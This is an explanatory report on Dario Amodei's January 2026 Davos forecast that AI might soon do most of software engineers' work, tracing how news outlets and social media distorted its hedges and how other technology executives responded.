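# How the software industry reacted to Dario Amodei's January 2026 forecast about software engineers

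## What Amodei said at Davos on 20 January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do. He was speaking at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. The forecast was one sentence in a half-hour conversation about a broader subject, but it became a reference point in the debate over what work AI would leave for programmers.

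Amodei worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic. The company develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. He therefore sees new models before the public does, and he has a product to sell to the firms that employ engineers. Anthropic was raising money at the time of the Davos meeting, and Amodei told the audience that its revenue had grown from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that by June 2026 the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public. This commercial interest is a reason to read his forecasts with care, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

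The session was titled "The Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across all intellectual work. Amodei shared the stage with Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated, as she had when the two men spoke in Paris a year earlier.

### Software engineers, coding agents and pull requests

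A software engineer does more than write code. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists among a developer's typical duties analysing users' needs, then designing, testing and developing software to meet them. For example, if a bank wants its customers to be able to freeze a lost card from their phones, someone has to find out what should happen to payments already under way, decide where in the bank's existing systems the change belongs, write the code, test it, release it without breaking anything else, and fix it when it fails. Coding, in the narrow sense, is writing the solution in a programming language once someone has decided what the solution is. Software engineering includes all of these steps, and "end to end" means from working out what is needed through to running and maintaining the result.

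*The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) placed in a loop. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, checks the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. Programmers using an ordinary chatbot have to copy the suggested code into the project and test it themselves.

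How much freedom a coding agent has depends on its user. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a range from a developer approving every action to an agent turning a bug report into a complete pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes into a project. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that colleagues can use a pull request to discuss the changes and catch mistakes before they are merged. Much of the world's software is developed on GitHub, so pull requests are one of the main places where people see the work of coding agents.

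### The remark and its hedges

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Minton Beddoes reminded Amodei of what he had said in Paris, that by 2026 or 2027 a single model would be able to do whatever people can, as well as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. She asked whether he still stood by that. He replied that exact timing was always hard to know but that he did not expect the forecast to turn out "that far off". He then described a process in which AI helps to build better AI. To show how far along it was, he turned to coding, although she had not asked about software engineers.

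As evidence, Amodei cited his own company, Anthropic, where he said some engineers tell him "I don't write any code anymore". They let the model write the code, then edit it themselves and "do the things around it". He then said, "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs [software engineers] do end to end". The Forum warns that its transcript, made with speech recognition software, may contain errors, but Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a separate transcript of the session, has the same wording.

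Amodei hedged this sentence heavily. "I think", "I don't know" and "might" all qualify the date, and "maybe" qualifies the step from most of the work to all of it. He gave no probability, and he didn't say whether "the model" meant the best one on sale or one that Anthropic might have only internally, or whether he meant engineers at AI companies or engineers everywhere. The difference between "most" and "all" is large in practice, because an engineer who must still do a tenth of the work, and know which tenth, still has a job.

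Taken literally, Amodei's forecast window runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. But he was not consistent about the timing. In February, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that "we'll be there in one or two years" on coding, explaining that he meant the ability to do it end to end. The later end of that range is early 2028. In the same conversation, he said that models were "already almost there for software engineering". The Davos figure looks more like a hunch than a date he had worked out.

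After giving the forecast, Amodei named some limits. He saw "a lot of uncertainty" about how fast the loop would close, because AI could not speed up every part of it, including chips, chip manufacturing and model training time. He could easily imagine the process taking a few years, found it very hard to imagine it taking longer, and guessed that it would go faster than people expected. These limits apply to his larger forecast about Nobel-level AI. A chip shortage delays the next model and could limit how many people can use the current one, but it does not stop the current model from writing software today. The "few years" therefore does not extend his six-to-twelve-month forecast about software engineers, although he gave the two only a few sentences apart.

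Amodei was also not the first technology executive to predict that engineering would soon be automated. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted the remark that May.

### Why he brought up coding at all

At Davos, Amodei treated software engineering mainly as a step towards AI models that speed up the development of their successors. He described a loop in which a company builds a model that is good at coding and AI research, then uses it to build the next model sooner than its staff could have done alone. The new model is better at both, so the generation after it arrives sooner still. How much this loop speeds up depends on how much of the work the models can take over.

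Recursive self-improvement is the far end of this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic published the essay on 4 June 2026, as Scientific American noted, and said in it that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. The essay divides the making of a model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The Davos forecast concerns engineering. Even if it came true in full, AI could not develop its own successor autonomously until models could do the research too. In May 2026, by Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, while large gaps remained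 in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

Amdahl's law also explains why faster coding does not speed up AI development by the same factor. If a share p of a job runs s times faster, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster. Suppose writing code takes half of the time needed to produce a new model, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The whole process then goes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding could only double the pace, because experiments and training runs would take as long as before. Amodei and the June essay both cite the law, and the essay gives an example from inside the company, where human review became the new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

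In early 2026, Amodei estimated to Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. The gain could be this small even though some engineers no longer wrote any code, because much of their work is not writing code. He expected the figure to keep climbing.

When Minton Beddoes asked at the end of the session what would have changed by the time they next met, Amodei said the biggest thing to watch was "AI systems building AI systems". Hassabis, who had been more cautious about dates, thought a slower pace might be better for society, and Amodei told him "I prefer your timelines". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay he previewed on stage and published later that month, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and able to work alone for days or weeks, could be as little as one to two years away,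 or considerably further out.

### What he said about jobs

Jobs came up later in the session. In May 2025 Amodei had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% (Fortune, 2026). Minton Beddoes pointed out that economists had so far found no discernible effect and blamed the recent rise in US unemployment on companies that had hired too many people after the pandemic. She then asked him about his forecast for entry-level jobs.

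He said he held about the same view. When he made the forecast, he said, there had been no effect on the labour market, and he had not claimed one. Now he thought there were "maybe" the first small signs in software and coding. He could foresee a time when Anthropic itself would need fewer people, first at the junior level and then at the intermediate level, and he said the company was thinking about how to handle that sensibly. In the Forum's transcript, he says of these early signs that "I even see it" within Anthropic, while Digital Watch's transcript has "I didn't see it". The Forum's version fits better with what follows, and The Decoder also reported that he was already seeing the effect at his company. In both transcripts, the need for fewer staff is in the future, and he gave no number or date.

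Amodei noted that his own forecasts seemed inconsistent. He had said that AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, but that it could take up to five to eliminate half of one category of jobs. He explained that there is a lag and that labour markets adapt. Most people once worked on farms, and when machines took over that work, later generations moved into factories and then offices. He worried that AI would improve so quickly that, at some point in the following one to five years, labour markets would no longer be able to adapt.

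In February, Amodei explained part of the lag. He told Patel that a single developer can start using Claude Code at once, but a large company has to take it through legal, security and compliance checks, persuade its leaders to spend the money, and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. He said big firms were adopting the tool faster than they usually adopt new technology, but were still many months behind start-ups. This is a plausible account of why jobs respond late, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Patel put the sceptical case to him that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the model cannot do the work, and that businesses hire humans all the time even though hiring is slow and risky.

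The forecasts also have different end dates. One to five years from May 2025 runs to May 2030, more than three years after the window for software engineering closes. Separately from both forecasts, Amodei commented on the whole economy in a Wall Street Journal interview at Davos, not in the session with Hassabis. He suggested that economic growth of 5 to 10% could go together with 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*.

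### Capability, practice and employment

The Davos forecast can be read as a claim about capability, practice or employment. On the capability reading, by January 2027 at the latest, some model could do most or all of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, whether or not anybody gives it those tasks. The practice reading is about what people actually use models to do, so a capable model that companies had not yet adopted would not count. On the employment reading, engineers lose their jobs. Tests of the models provide evidence about capability, records of how teams work provide evidence about practice, and payrolls and job advertisements provide evidence about employment. A good result on one of these can occur alongside a poor result on another.

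Amodei's words fit the capability reading best. He was asked what a model would be able to do, and the loop he described needs models that can do the work inside an AI company, regardless of what happens at a bank or an insurer. The practice reading also has some support, because he spoke of what the model "is doing" and cited engineers who had already changed how they work. But they were Anthropic's engineers, and his later account of slow adoption suggests he did not expect every employer to reach the same point within a year.

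Even the capability reading depends on what the job includes. Patel objected that a software engineer in Amodei's position also writes long memos about where the company should go. Amodei replied that this was the company's job, and that software engineering included writing design documents but not those memos. He listed compiling code, setting up computers, testing features and writing memos among the end-to-end tasks. He did not list finding out what users need, which comes first in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of the occupation. A model could therefore satisfy his version of the forecast without doing everything in the Bureau's description.

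The employment reading has the least support, because the sentence is not about layoffs and Amodei gave a separate, longer range when the subject of jobs arose. He told Patel that people had repeatedly misunderstood his forecasts about code, including one from March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of it, which some took to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He called the two claims "worlds apart" and set out the steps between them. First, models write 90% of the code, then all of it. Next, they do 90% of engineers' tasks end to end, then all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers would still have work, because they could move up to managing the models and to other new duties. He placed a 90% fall in demand for software engineers after that, and said he thought it would happen too, but gave no date.

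## How the press reported the remark

On 20 January, the forecast about software engineers was one of several remarks reporters could have led with. That evening, Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) opened with Amodei's comparison of AI chips to nuclear weapons, which he made while arguing against selling chips to China. The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry level jobs* focused on junior staff and internships. From 21 January, a series of articles led with the software engineer forecast.

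Many of these articles quoted "most, maybe all" correctly. The meaning changed where writers paraphrased the remark, chiefly in headlines, opening sentences and passing mentions in articles on other subjects. Small's *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (2026), in the business magazine Entrepreneur, said Amodei believed engineers "may soon be an extinct species", then quoted him accurately in the next sentence. Haider's *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months* (2026), on the financial news site Benzinga, had a firmer verb in its headline than anywhere in the article. Storyboard18's *AI could take over most coding tasks within a year* (2026) instead understated the forecast.

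Fortune's writers described the same sentence in three ways within a week. On 23 January, Kahn (2026) gave it one line in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, an article about a different dispute. In *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout will be*, published about eight hours later, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2026), listed it among executives' views on jobs. Nolan's (2026) *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, published on 29 January, came much closer to what Amodei had said. The boldest headline, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*, probably came later. The article is undated but quotes a post of 6 February, which puts it at least eight days after Nolan's.

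| Source | Date (2026) | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei at Davos | 20 January | "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of the work end to end |
| Small, Entrepreneur | 21 January | Engineers "may soon be an extinct species" |
| Haider, Benzinga | 21 January | AI models "will replace software engineers in 6-12 months" (headline) |
| Storyboard18 | 22 January | AI "could take over most coding tasks within a year" (headline) |
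| Kahn, Fortune | 23 January | Models "would replace the work of all software developers within a year" |
| Shontell, Fortune | 23 January | Engineers "are six to 12 months from being obsolete" |
| Nolan, Fortune | 29 January | The industry "may be just six to twelve months away" from having AI do "most or all" of engineers' work, start to finish |
| IBTimes UK | 6 February or later | The coding profession "could disappear within a year" (headline) |

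### How the meaning changed

Kahn and Shontell both dropped the hedges. Kahn wrote that models "would" replace the work, and Shontell introduced the claim with "noting", a verb normally used for facts. Haider altered a direct quotation. The version in the Benzinga article, "I think we might be six to 12 months away", omits the words "I don't know" without an ellipsis. It also ends with what "we" do end to end, but Amodei said "SWEs". Haider's headline puts "I don't write any code anymore" next to Amodei's name, as if he were describing his own habits, when he was repeating what some of his engineers had told him. In a disclaimer under the article, Benzinga states that it produced the piece partly with AI tools and that editors reviewed it, but does not explain where the errors came from.

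IBTimes UK wrote that Amodei "did not frame his remarks as speculation", but he did so in the very sentence the article is about. He presented only a narrower claim as fact, that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code. According to the article, he also told "the Davos audience" that there is a kind of Moore's Law for intelligence. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) That line does not appear in the World Economic Forum's transcript of the session. It probably comes from his separate interview with the Wall Street Journal at Davos, since *Read With Me*, Chiang's notes on that interview, records the same comparison. According to those notes, Amodei also said in the interview that software engineers still had work to do for now, which is hard to reconcile with a headline about a disappearing profession.

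Kahn wrote "all" instead of "most, maybe all". Rahul M (2026) used "everything" in the headline of an article for the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'*, and put this stronger version in quotation marks. One source of the change was a 20 January post by the X account @slow_developer, which contained what looked like a quotation from Amodei saying that models "doing all of what software engineers do end-to-end" might be 6 to 12 months away. The post kept "might" but dropped "most, maybe". Windows Central's *Engineers don’t write code anymore* used this version in its opening section, crediting the post, and printed the correct sentence further down. Haider embedded the same post above his own version of the quotation. Readers of either article therefore saw two different forecasts in quotation marks, with no indication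 of which one Amodei had made.

The change from work to workers matters more, because it turns a claim about capability into one about employment. Kahn used "all" but still referred to "the work of" developers, while "extinct", "obsolete" and "disappear" describe the people or the profession. The writers had some reason to think about jobs, since Amodei said later in the session that he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people. But he gave no date for that, and Shontell attached the six to twelve months to it. Kahn made a similar slip with the jobs forecast, reporting that 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years, when Amodei's figure was for entry-level white-collar jobs.

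Most of the articles also left out that Amodei had brought up coding to explain how AI might speed up the building of better AI. Without that context, his caveats were hard to understand. In his last paragraph, Small reported that Amodei was not certain how fast "the transition" would happen because chip manufacturing and model training can't yet be automated. Small applied this uncertainty to how soon companies could do without programmers, but it concerned how soon better models would arrive.

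M described the loop differently, writing that AI "takes over the full process of software development, from initial creation to completion", and did not mention models helping to build their successors. M also reported that the warning "asked users to master AI systems soon". The nearest match in the World Economic Forum's transcript is from Demis Hassabis, who said he would tell undergraduates to become very proficient with the new tools. Windows Central and Haider both explained the loop correctly, despite their trouble with the quotation.

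Two outlets understated the forecast. Storyboard18 reduced software engineering to "most coding tasks", and American Bazaar narrowed it further to "most routine software coding work". Both kept a "may" or a "could", but left out the design, testing and maintenance that "end to end" covers. Amodei had just said that some of his engineers let the model write all their code, so predicting that AI might take over most routine coding within a year would have been a modest forecast for him.

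Nolan's paraphrase is the best in the table. It keeps "may", "most or all" and the idea of work from start to finish, and it describes the work rather than the people doing it. She also wrote that "some" engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code, whereas Haider wrote "engineers at Anthropic". She left out the argument about AI research, but her article was about how much code AI was writing, and the paraphrase is accurate without it.

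Other outlets conveyed Amodei's uncertainty fairly in their articles but not in their headlines. M quoted "I think… I don't know…" in full and devoted a section to the doubts, but called the forecast a "terrifying prediction" in its headline. Windows Central quoted him saying that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that closing the loop could take a few years, but its headline said AI was about to "eat the entire profession".

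### Social media posts as public reaction

Small wrote that the prediction had "sparked intense debate on social media" and supported this with two unattributed posts. One read, "Software Engineering Will Be Automatable in 12 Months. Yeah, we're cooked." The other mostly repeated Amodei's forecast and added that engineers would become editors. Neither post disagreed with him, so they are weak evidence of a debate. Ganguly, writing for the Indian site Startuppedia, used the same two posts and punctuated them so that "Yeah, we're cooked" seems to come from a second person. Because both articles rely on the same posts, they provide only one very small sample between them.

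American Bazaar reported an X post that presented the sentence about engineering being "automatable in 12 months" as a quotation from Amodei. The user asked why the United States still imported workers on H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners, and also argued that India's "tech talent" could become nearly worthless within a few years. Amodei said nothing about visas or India in the session, and he never used the word "automatable". The sentence appears to be someone's summary that was later attributed to him as a quotation, though the articles do not show who wrote it first.

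That post drew more than 400 comments, many of them from Indians who objected to being singled out. Vin Nair, founder of a rock band based in the United Arab Emirates, answered "See you in 5 years" and said India wasn't scared of a start-up's prediction. An Indian software developer asked why AI would wipe out tech workers in India but not in the US or other countries. Prashant Hegde, founder of the Indian company Floto, thought the effect would be worldwide, but he had seen Indian engineers adapting quickly, and even interns building systems with Claude Code. He told Americans to worry less about visas than about remote workers, who need only a laptop and an internet connection. Most of this argument was about immigration and national pride. Hegde's comments show that someone could reject the insult to Indian engineers and still think Amodei was right about the models.

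We can't infer from these posts what developers in general thought. People chose whether to post, and journalists then picked a few posts from a large number without explaining how. Angry or funny reactions are more likely to be posted and quoted than indifferent ones. Entrepreneur gives no sign that either user writes software, and American Bazaar identifies only one of the three people it quotes in reply as a developer. The 400 comments were all on one provocative post, and some users may have commented several times. To find out how common alarm or disbelief was among developers, someone would have had to put the same question to a sample that included developers who never post about AI.

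IBTimes UK made the strongest claim about developers' feelings, writing that for "thousands of developers worldwide" the remark felt like "a redundancy notice", but it quoted no developer who said so. It quoted Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, as saying that "the era of humans writing code is over". Dahl posted this on 19 January, and Digital Watch lists the Davos session for 12:30 the next day, so he cannot have been responding to Amodei's forecast, although the article makes the quote read like an endorsement of it. Developers made more reasoned objections in longer pieces and in discussions that these news stories did not quote.

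### The viral post of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, more than seven months after Davos, a post with the headline "Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers in 6 to 12 Months" went viral. Small's Entrepreneur article of 21 January had the same headline. This is the strongest evidence that the post recycled the January story, because a reporter covering a new interview would be unlikely to write the same thirteen words.

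Amodei's public remarks around that date are not another source for it. In the last week of August he appeared on CNBC with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce. Investors had worried since the start of the year that Anthropic's products would ruin firms like Benioff's. According to 凤凰网's *AI会冲垮软件业？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, Amodei said that Anthropic did not intend to destroy anyone and that the two companies were big customers of each other. The report contains no forecast about engineers.

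Amodei used a similar time range shortly afterwards, which could confuse anyone trying to trace the post. On 13 September, nine days after the post had spread, Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quoted him as expecting the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" in "the next six months to a year". He was describing AI capabilities in general and did not mention software engineers. The September post is therefore best treated as the January remark recirculated without its date.

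Because the post gave no date, anyone who took it as news would have expected the change between March and September 2027. Counted from Davos, the window had been open since July and had less than five months left. The post could also make Amodei appear to repeat one prediction while moving its deadline. Entrepreneur had already published a similar headline in March 2025, *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Will Take Over Coding in 12 Months* (Shibu, 2025). That earlier forecast was that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and all of it within a year. Someone who remembered all three headlines might count three forecasts of the same event, when Amodei had made two forecasts, one about writing code and another about the whole of an engineer's work.

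## How other executives answered in January and February

Few executives directly answered Amodei's forecast about software engineers. Journalists collected many remarks that seemed to support or contradict it, but most of the speakers were discussing jobs in general, human-level AI or the share prices of software companies, and almost all had a commercial interest in what they said.

| Speaker | Date (2026) | Subject of the remark | Connection to Amodei |
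|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 20 January | Progress towards AGI; junior jobs | Shared the stage with him |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Reported 23 January | Limits of language models | Spoke separately; a journalist compared them |
| Bill McDermott, ServiceNow; Taso Du Val, Toptal; David Sacks, Trump administration | Reported 23 January | Jobs in general | A journalist listed their views with his |
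| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 26 January | The engineer's job; OpenAI's hiring | Spoke at OpenAI's own event for developers |
| Ravi Kumar, Cognizant; Srinivas Tallapragada, Salesforce | Reported 27 January | Hiring and retraining | A journalist set their views against his jobs forecast |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Early February | Demand for software products | Reacted to a fall in share prices |
| Sridhar Vembu, Zoho | 6 February | Programmers' livelihoods | Reacted to AI-built software; answered Amodei in another post |
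| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | 11 February | White-collar tasks | A journalist compared them |
| Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna | Reported 17 February | White-collar jobs | Named him and agreed |
| Boris Cherny, Anthropic | 19 February | The job title "software engineer" | Works for him |

### Hassabis and LeCun on what the models can do

Right after Amodei gave his forecast, Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis whether he still put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50%. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he was on about the same timeline. He did not dispute the six to twelve months for software engineers. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science, partly because people can verify the output. A computer can test a program in seconds, while a chemist may have to make a predicted compound to find out whether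 it works. Quick checks also help in training, because developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass.

This supports Amodei on coding, narrowly defined, but less so on the rest of an engineer's job. A test shows whether code does what the person who wrote the test wanted. At the bank adding a card freeze, for example, somebody has to decide what happens to pending payments before anyone can write a test for it. Hassabis made a similar point about science, where he thought finding the right question was much harder than solving an existing problem. Kahn reported that in a later Google-sponsored talk at Davos, Hassabis named several things AI still lacked, including better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. Both matter in software, where an engineer may build up years of knowledge about one system. A coding agent can recover some of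 that knowledge by reading the code and its documentation, but not the parts that nobody wrote down.

The two men disagreed more about what would follow once AI could code. Hassabis could see AI improving itself in coding and mathematics, but he said it remained to be seen whether the whole self-improvement loop could close without a human. He thought closing it in messier fields, where answers take longer to check, might require AGI first. Robots and other hardware could slow it further. Amodei later told the audience that their difference over dates "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Someone could therefore accept Hassabis's later date for AGI and still expect Amodei to be right about software engineers.

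Hassabis expected AI to start affecting junior roles and internships in 2026, and said he could already feel "maybe like a slowdown in hiring". But he thought new and perhaps more meaningful jobs would appear over roughly the next five years, as they had after earlier breakthroughs. He suggested that students might gain more from mastering the new tools than from a traditional internship. After AGI, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". Hassabis leads the laboratory behind Gemini, which competes with Claude, so he also had models to sell, but it is hard to see how his more cautious dates would help sales.

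Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went much further in a separate talk at Davos. He argued that large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence. He said they have succeeded because "language is easy", while the physical world is hard. They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but there are still no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. He thinks they lack a world model, an internal model of how things work that would let them connect cause and effect and predict what is most likely to happen next. LeCun was also making the case for his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which aims to build world models from video. He had left Meta in November 2025 to found it.

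LeCun's argument is weak evidence against the Davos forecast. He listed writing code among the things language models can already do, and software engineering doesn't require a model to handle physical objects. An AI could fall well short of human intelligence in general and still do most of the tasks in one occupation.

One part of his argument does apply to software. LeCun said he could not imagine building agentic systems that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. Engineers have to make such predictions whenever they change a system that customers are using. But people were already using coding agents when he said this, and an agent can often make a change in a test environment and look at the result instead of predicting it. That does not work for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. LeCun's point is a better reason to supervise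 coding agents than to doubt that they can do engineering.

### Retraining, hiring and demand

After returning from Davos, Kahn (2026) wrote in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* that he "got the sense that few" of the senior executives he had met there agreed with Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs. He gave no count, so this is one reporter's impression, and he did not report asking them about software engineers. His explanation was that Amodei might judge how fast companies adopt AI by what happens at Anthropic, while businesses outside the technology industry move more slowly. An executive could agree with Kahn about that and still expect a model to be capable of most software engineering by January 2027.

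Srinivas Tallapragada, chief engineering and customer success officer at Salesforce, argued that companies could move people into new roles. He told Kahn that internal candidates had filled 50% of the company's openings in 2025, up from a historical average of 19%. Some customer support agents had become "forward deployed engineers", who work at customers' offices and help them set up the AI agents that Salesforce sells, so the retraining also supports its sales.

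The 50% figure is a share of hires, and Kahn did not give the total, so a hiring slowdown alone could have produced it. Suppose a company fills 1,000 jobs a year, 190 of them with its own people. If it then cuts outside hires from 810 to 190 and still moves 190 of its own staff, the internal share rises to 50%. Salesforce may well have retrained many more people than usual, but the percentage isn't enough to establish that.

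Bill McDermott, chief executive of ServiceNow, told Shontell that he had promised a few years earlier not to lay anyone off. He had asked his managers to hire only "nines and tens", and saw no reason to get rid of such people later. The company, which sells software that automates office work, was already using AI agents to replace some job functions among its 30,000 employees. Some people from its IT department now managed the agents, and others had retrained for new roles through an in-house programme. McDermott accepted that AI could take over work, but not that the workers had to leave. His promise does nothing for graduates whom the company would otherwise have hired, and Hassabis expected to see the first effects in junior hiring.

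Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the IT services company Cognizant, said he was hiring more graduates than ever. He told Kahn that they learned quickly, often arrived with AI skills and could be as productive as experienced employees with AI's help. Kahn objected that a growing number of studies, including some on software development, seemed to show that experienced professionals got the most from AI because they could judge its work better. Kumar answered that companies needed experienced people for "problem finding", which he thought would become the most important human role as AI took on more of the problem solving.

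Kumar's two points are hard to reconcile, because he also said that experienced people get "the license to do problem finding" from knowing how to solve problems. If AI solves most of the problems that graduates used to practise on, it's not clear how they will get that experience. Kumar's broader case was that companies could gain about $4.5 trillion in US labour productivity from existing AI if they redesigned their workflows and retrained their staff. The figure comes from research by Cognizant, which sells that kind of help.

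Other executives thought that AI would create new demand. Taso Du Val, who runs the freelance network Toptal and earns money when companies hire freelancers, told Shontell that he saw demand for workers rising in many areas. Shontell did not report which areas, so it is unclear whether he meant programming. Raj Sharma, a global managing partner at the accounting firm EY, gave Kahn a more specific example. Much of the tax work that mid-sized companies needed had never been profitable for EY, but AI agents now made it profitable with a smaller team of tax experts. Sharma put this new market at $6 billion and said EY could serve it "without firing a single employee". EY profits from that market, but his explanation is plausible, and something similar could happen in software if lower costs made many small projects worth doing.

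David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought current employment figures showed that the worry about jobs was overblown. He feared that American pessimism could help China win the AI race. His work gave him financial and political reasons to want optimism about AI. Amodei had agreed on stage that the effect on jobs he forecast had not yet happened, so current figures could not show that he was wrong.

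Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was not at Davos, but he spoke at a town hall for developers on 26 January, six days after Amodei's forecast. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that he said "what it means to be an engineer is going to super change". He expected the time engineers spend typing and debugging code to change a great deal. He also applied the argument about demand to software itself. He thought many people would use software written for one person or a small group, and that this would increase the demand for people who can tell computers what to do, who are also the people to whom OpenAI sells Codex.

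Altman's conclusion depends on how much more software the world wants. If each engineer can produce three times as much, the number of engineers stays the same only if demand for their software also triples. Altman also predicted that agents would write small, task-specific programs whenever a user needed one. Users could then meet some of the new demand without an engineer. He was more definite about hiring at OpenAI. Asked whether AI had changed it, he said the company planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow", though it would still add staff (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*).

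At a conference in San Francisco in early February, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the idea that AI would replace software companies' products "the most illogical thing in the world", according to Business Chief's *NVIDIA's CEO*. Investors had just sold shares in software and IT services companies after Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Huang argued that software products are tools and that there would still be a need for them. He was talking about whether customers would keep buying software, which they could do even if AI wrote all of it, so his remark sounds like a rebuttal of Amodei only when quoted alone. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it gains from growth in AI and loses if investors become afraid of the technology.

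### Executives who agreed or went further

An unnamed Big Tech executive made the bluntest statement in Shontell's article, saying that AI would start by assisting workers but was ultimately a human "substitute", and that as it improved it could replace people in nearly every job, one by one. Like Amodei, the executive pointed to engineers who had already stopped writing code. Anonymity may have let the executive speak more candidly, but it also prevents readers from knowing what the executive's company sells. Another unnamed executive, who led a technology company in Asia, expected jobs to fall steeply over the next few years and then rise steeply, and planned to keep the company's workforce at about its current size.

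Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a broader forecast than Amodei's in an interview that the Financial Times published on 11 February. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks" and said that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. That period ends between February and August 2027, counting from the interview. In the full headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, Angelo (2026) changed "most" of those tasks to "all white-collar work", much as other journalists had done with Amodei's forecast.

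Suleyman said that software developers were already using "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production". This is a much weaker claim than Amodei's, since a developer who accepts an AI's suggestions all day is still doing the engineering. The Decoder compared Suleyman's forecast with Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs and noted that Microsoft had invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft also sells Copilot, an AI tool for office work, so it would profit if either man was right.

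Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, did mention Amodei. "I'm more in Dario's camp," he said on the 20VC podcast, and explained that he expected "a very big shift" in white-collar work. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) compared this with Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level jobs. A journalist, rather than Siemiatkowski, made the connection to the Davos forecast, in Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, which gave the forecast's timeline of six to twelve months as background.

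Siemiatkowski expected Klarna to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs. About 20% of the staff leave each year, and he thought AI would let those who stayed build everything the company had planned. If Klarna replaced nobody, it would have about 1,920 employees after two years (3,000 × 0.8 × 0.8), so a decline lasting until 2030 would be slow enough that it could still replace roughly half of the people who left. He also expected some jobs to survive, especially those that depend on personal relationships with retailers. Klarna's shares had fallen about 59% since the company went public in September 2025, which gave him a reason to tell investors that it could grow with a smaller payroll.

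Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development at Anthropic, made the February forecast closest in subject to Amodei's. On Lenny's Podcast on 19 February, he predicted that by the end of 2026 "everyone is going to be a product manager, and everyone codes". A product manager decides what a product should do and why. "The title software engineer is going to start to go away", he said, and "builder" would replace it. He added that this would be "painful for a lot of people". Cherny's agreement is not independent support, because he works for Amodei and Claude Code would have many more potential customers if everyone coded.

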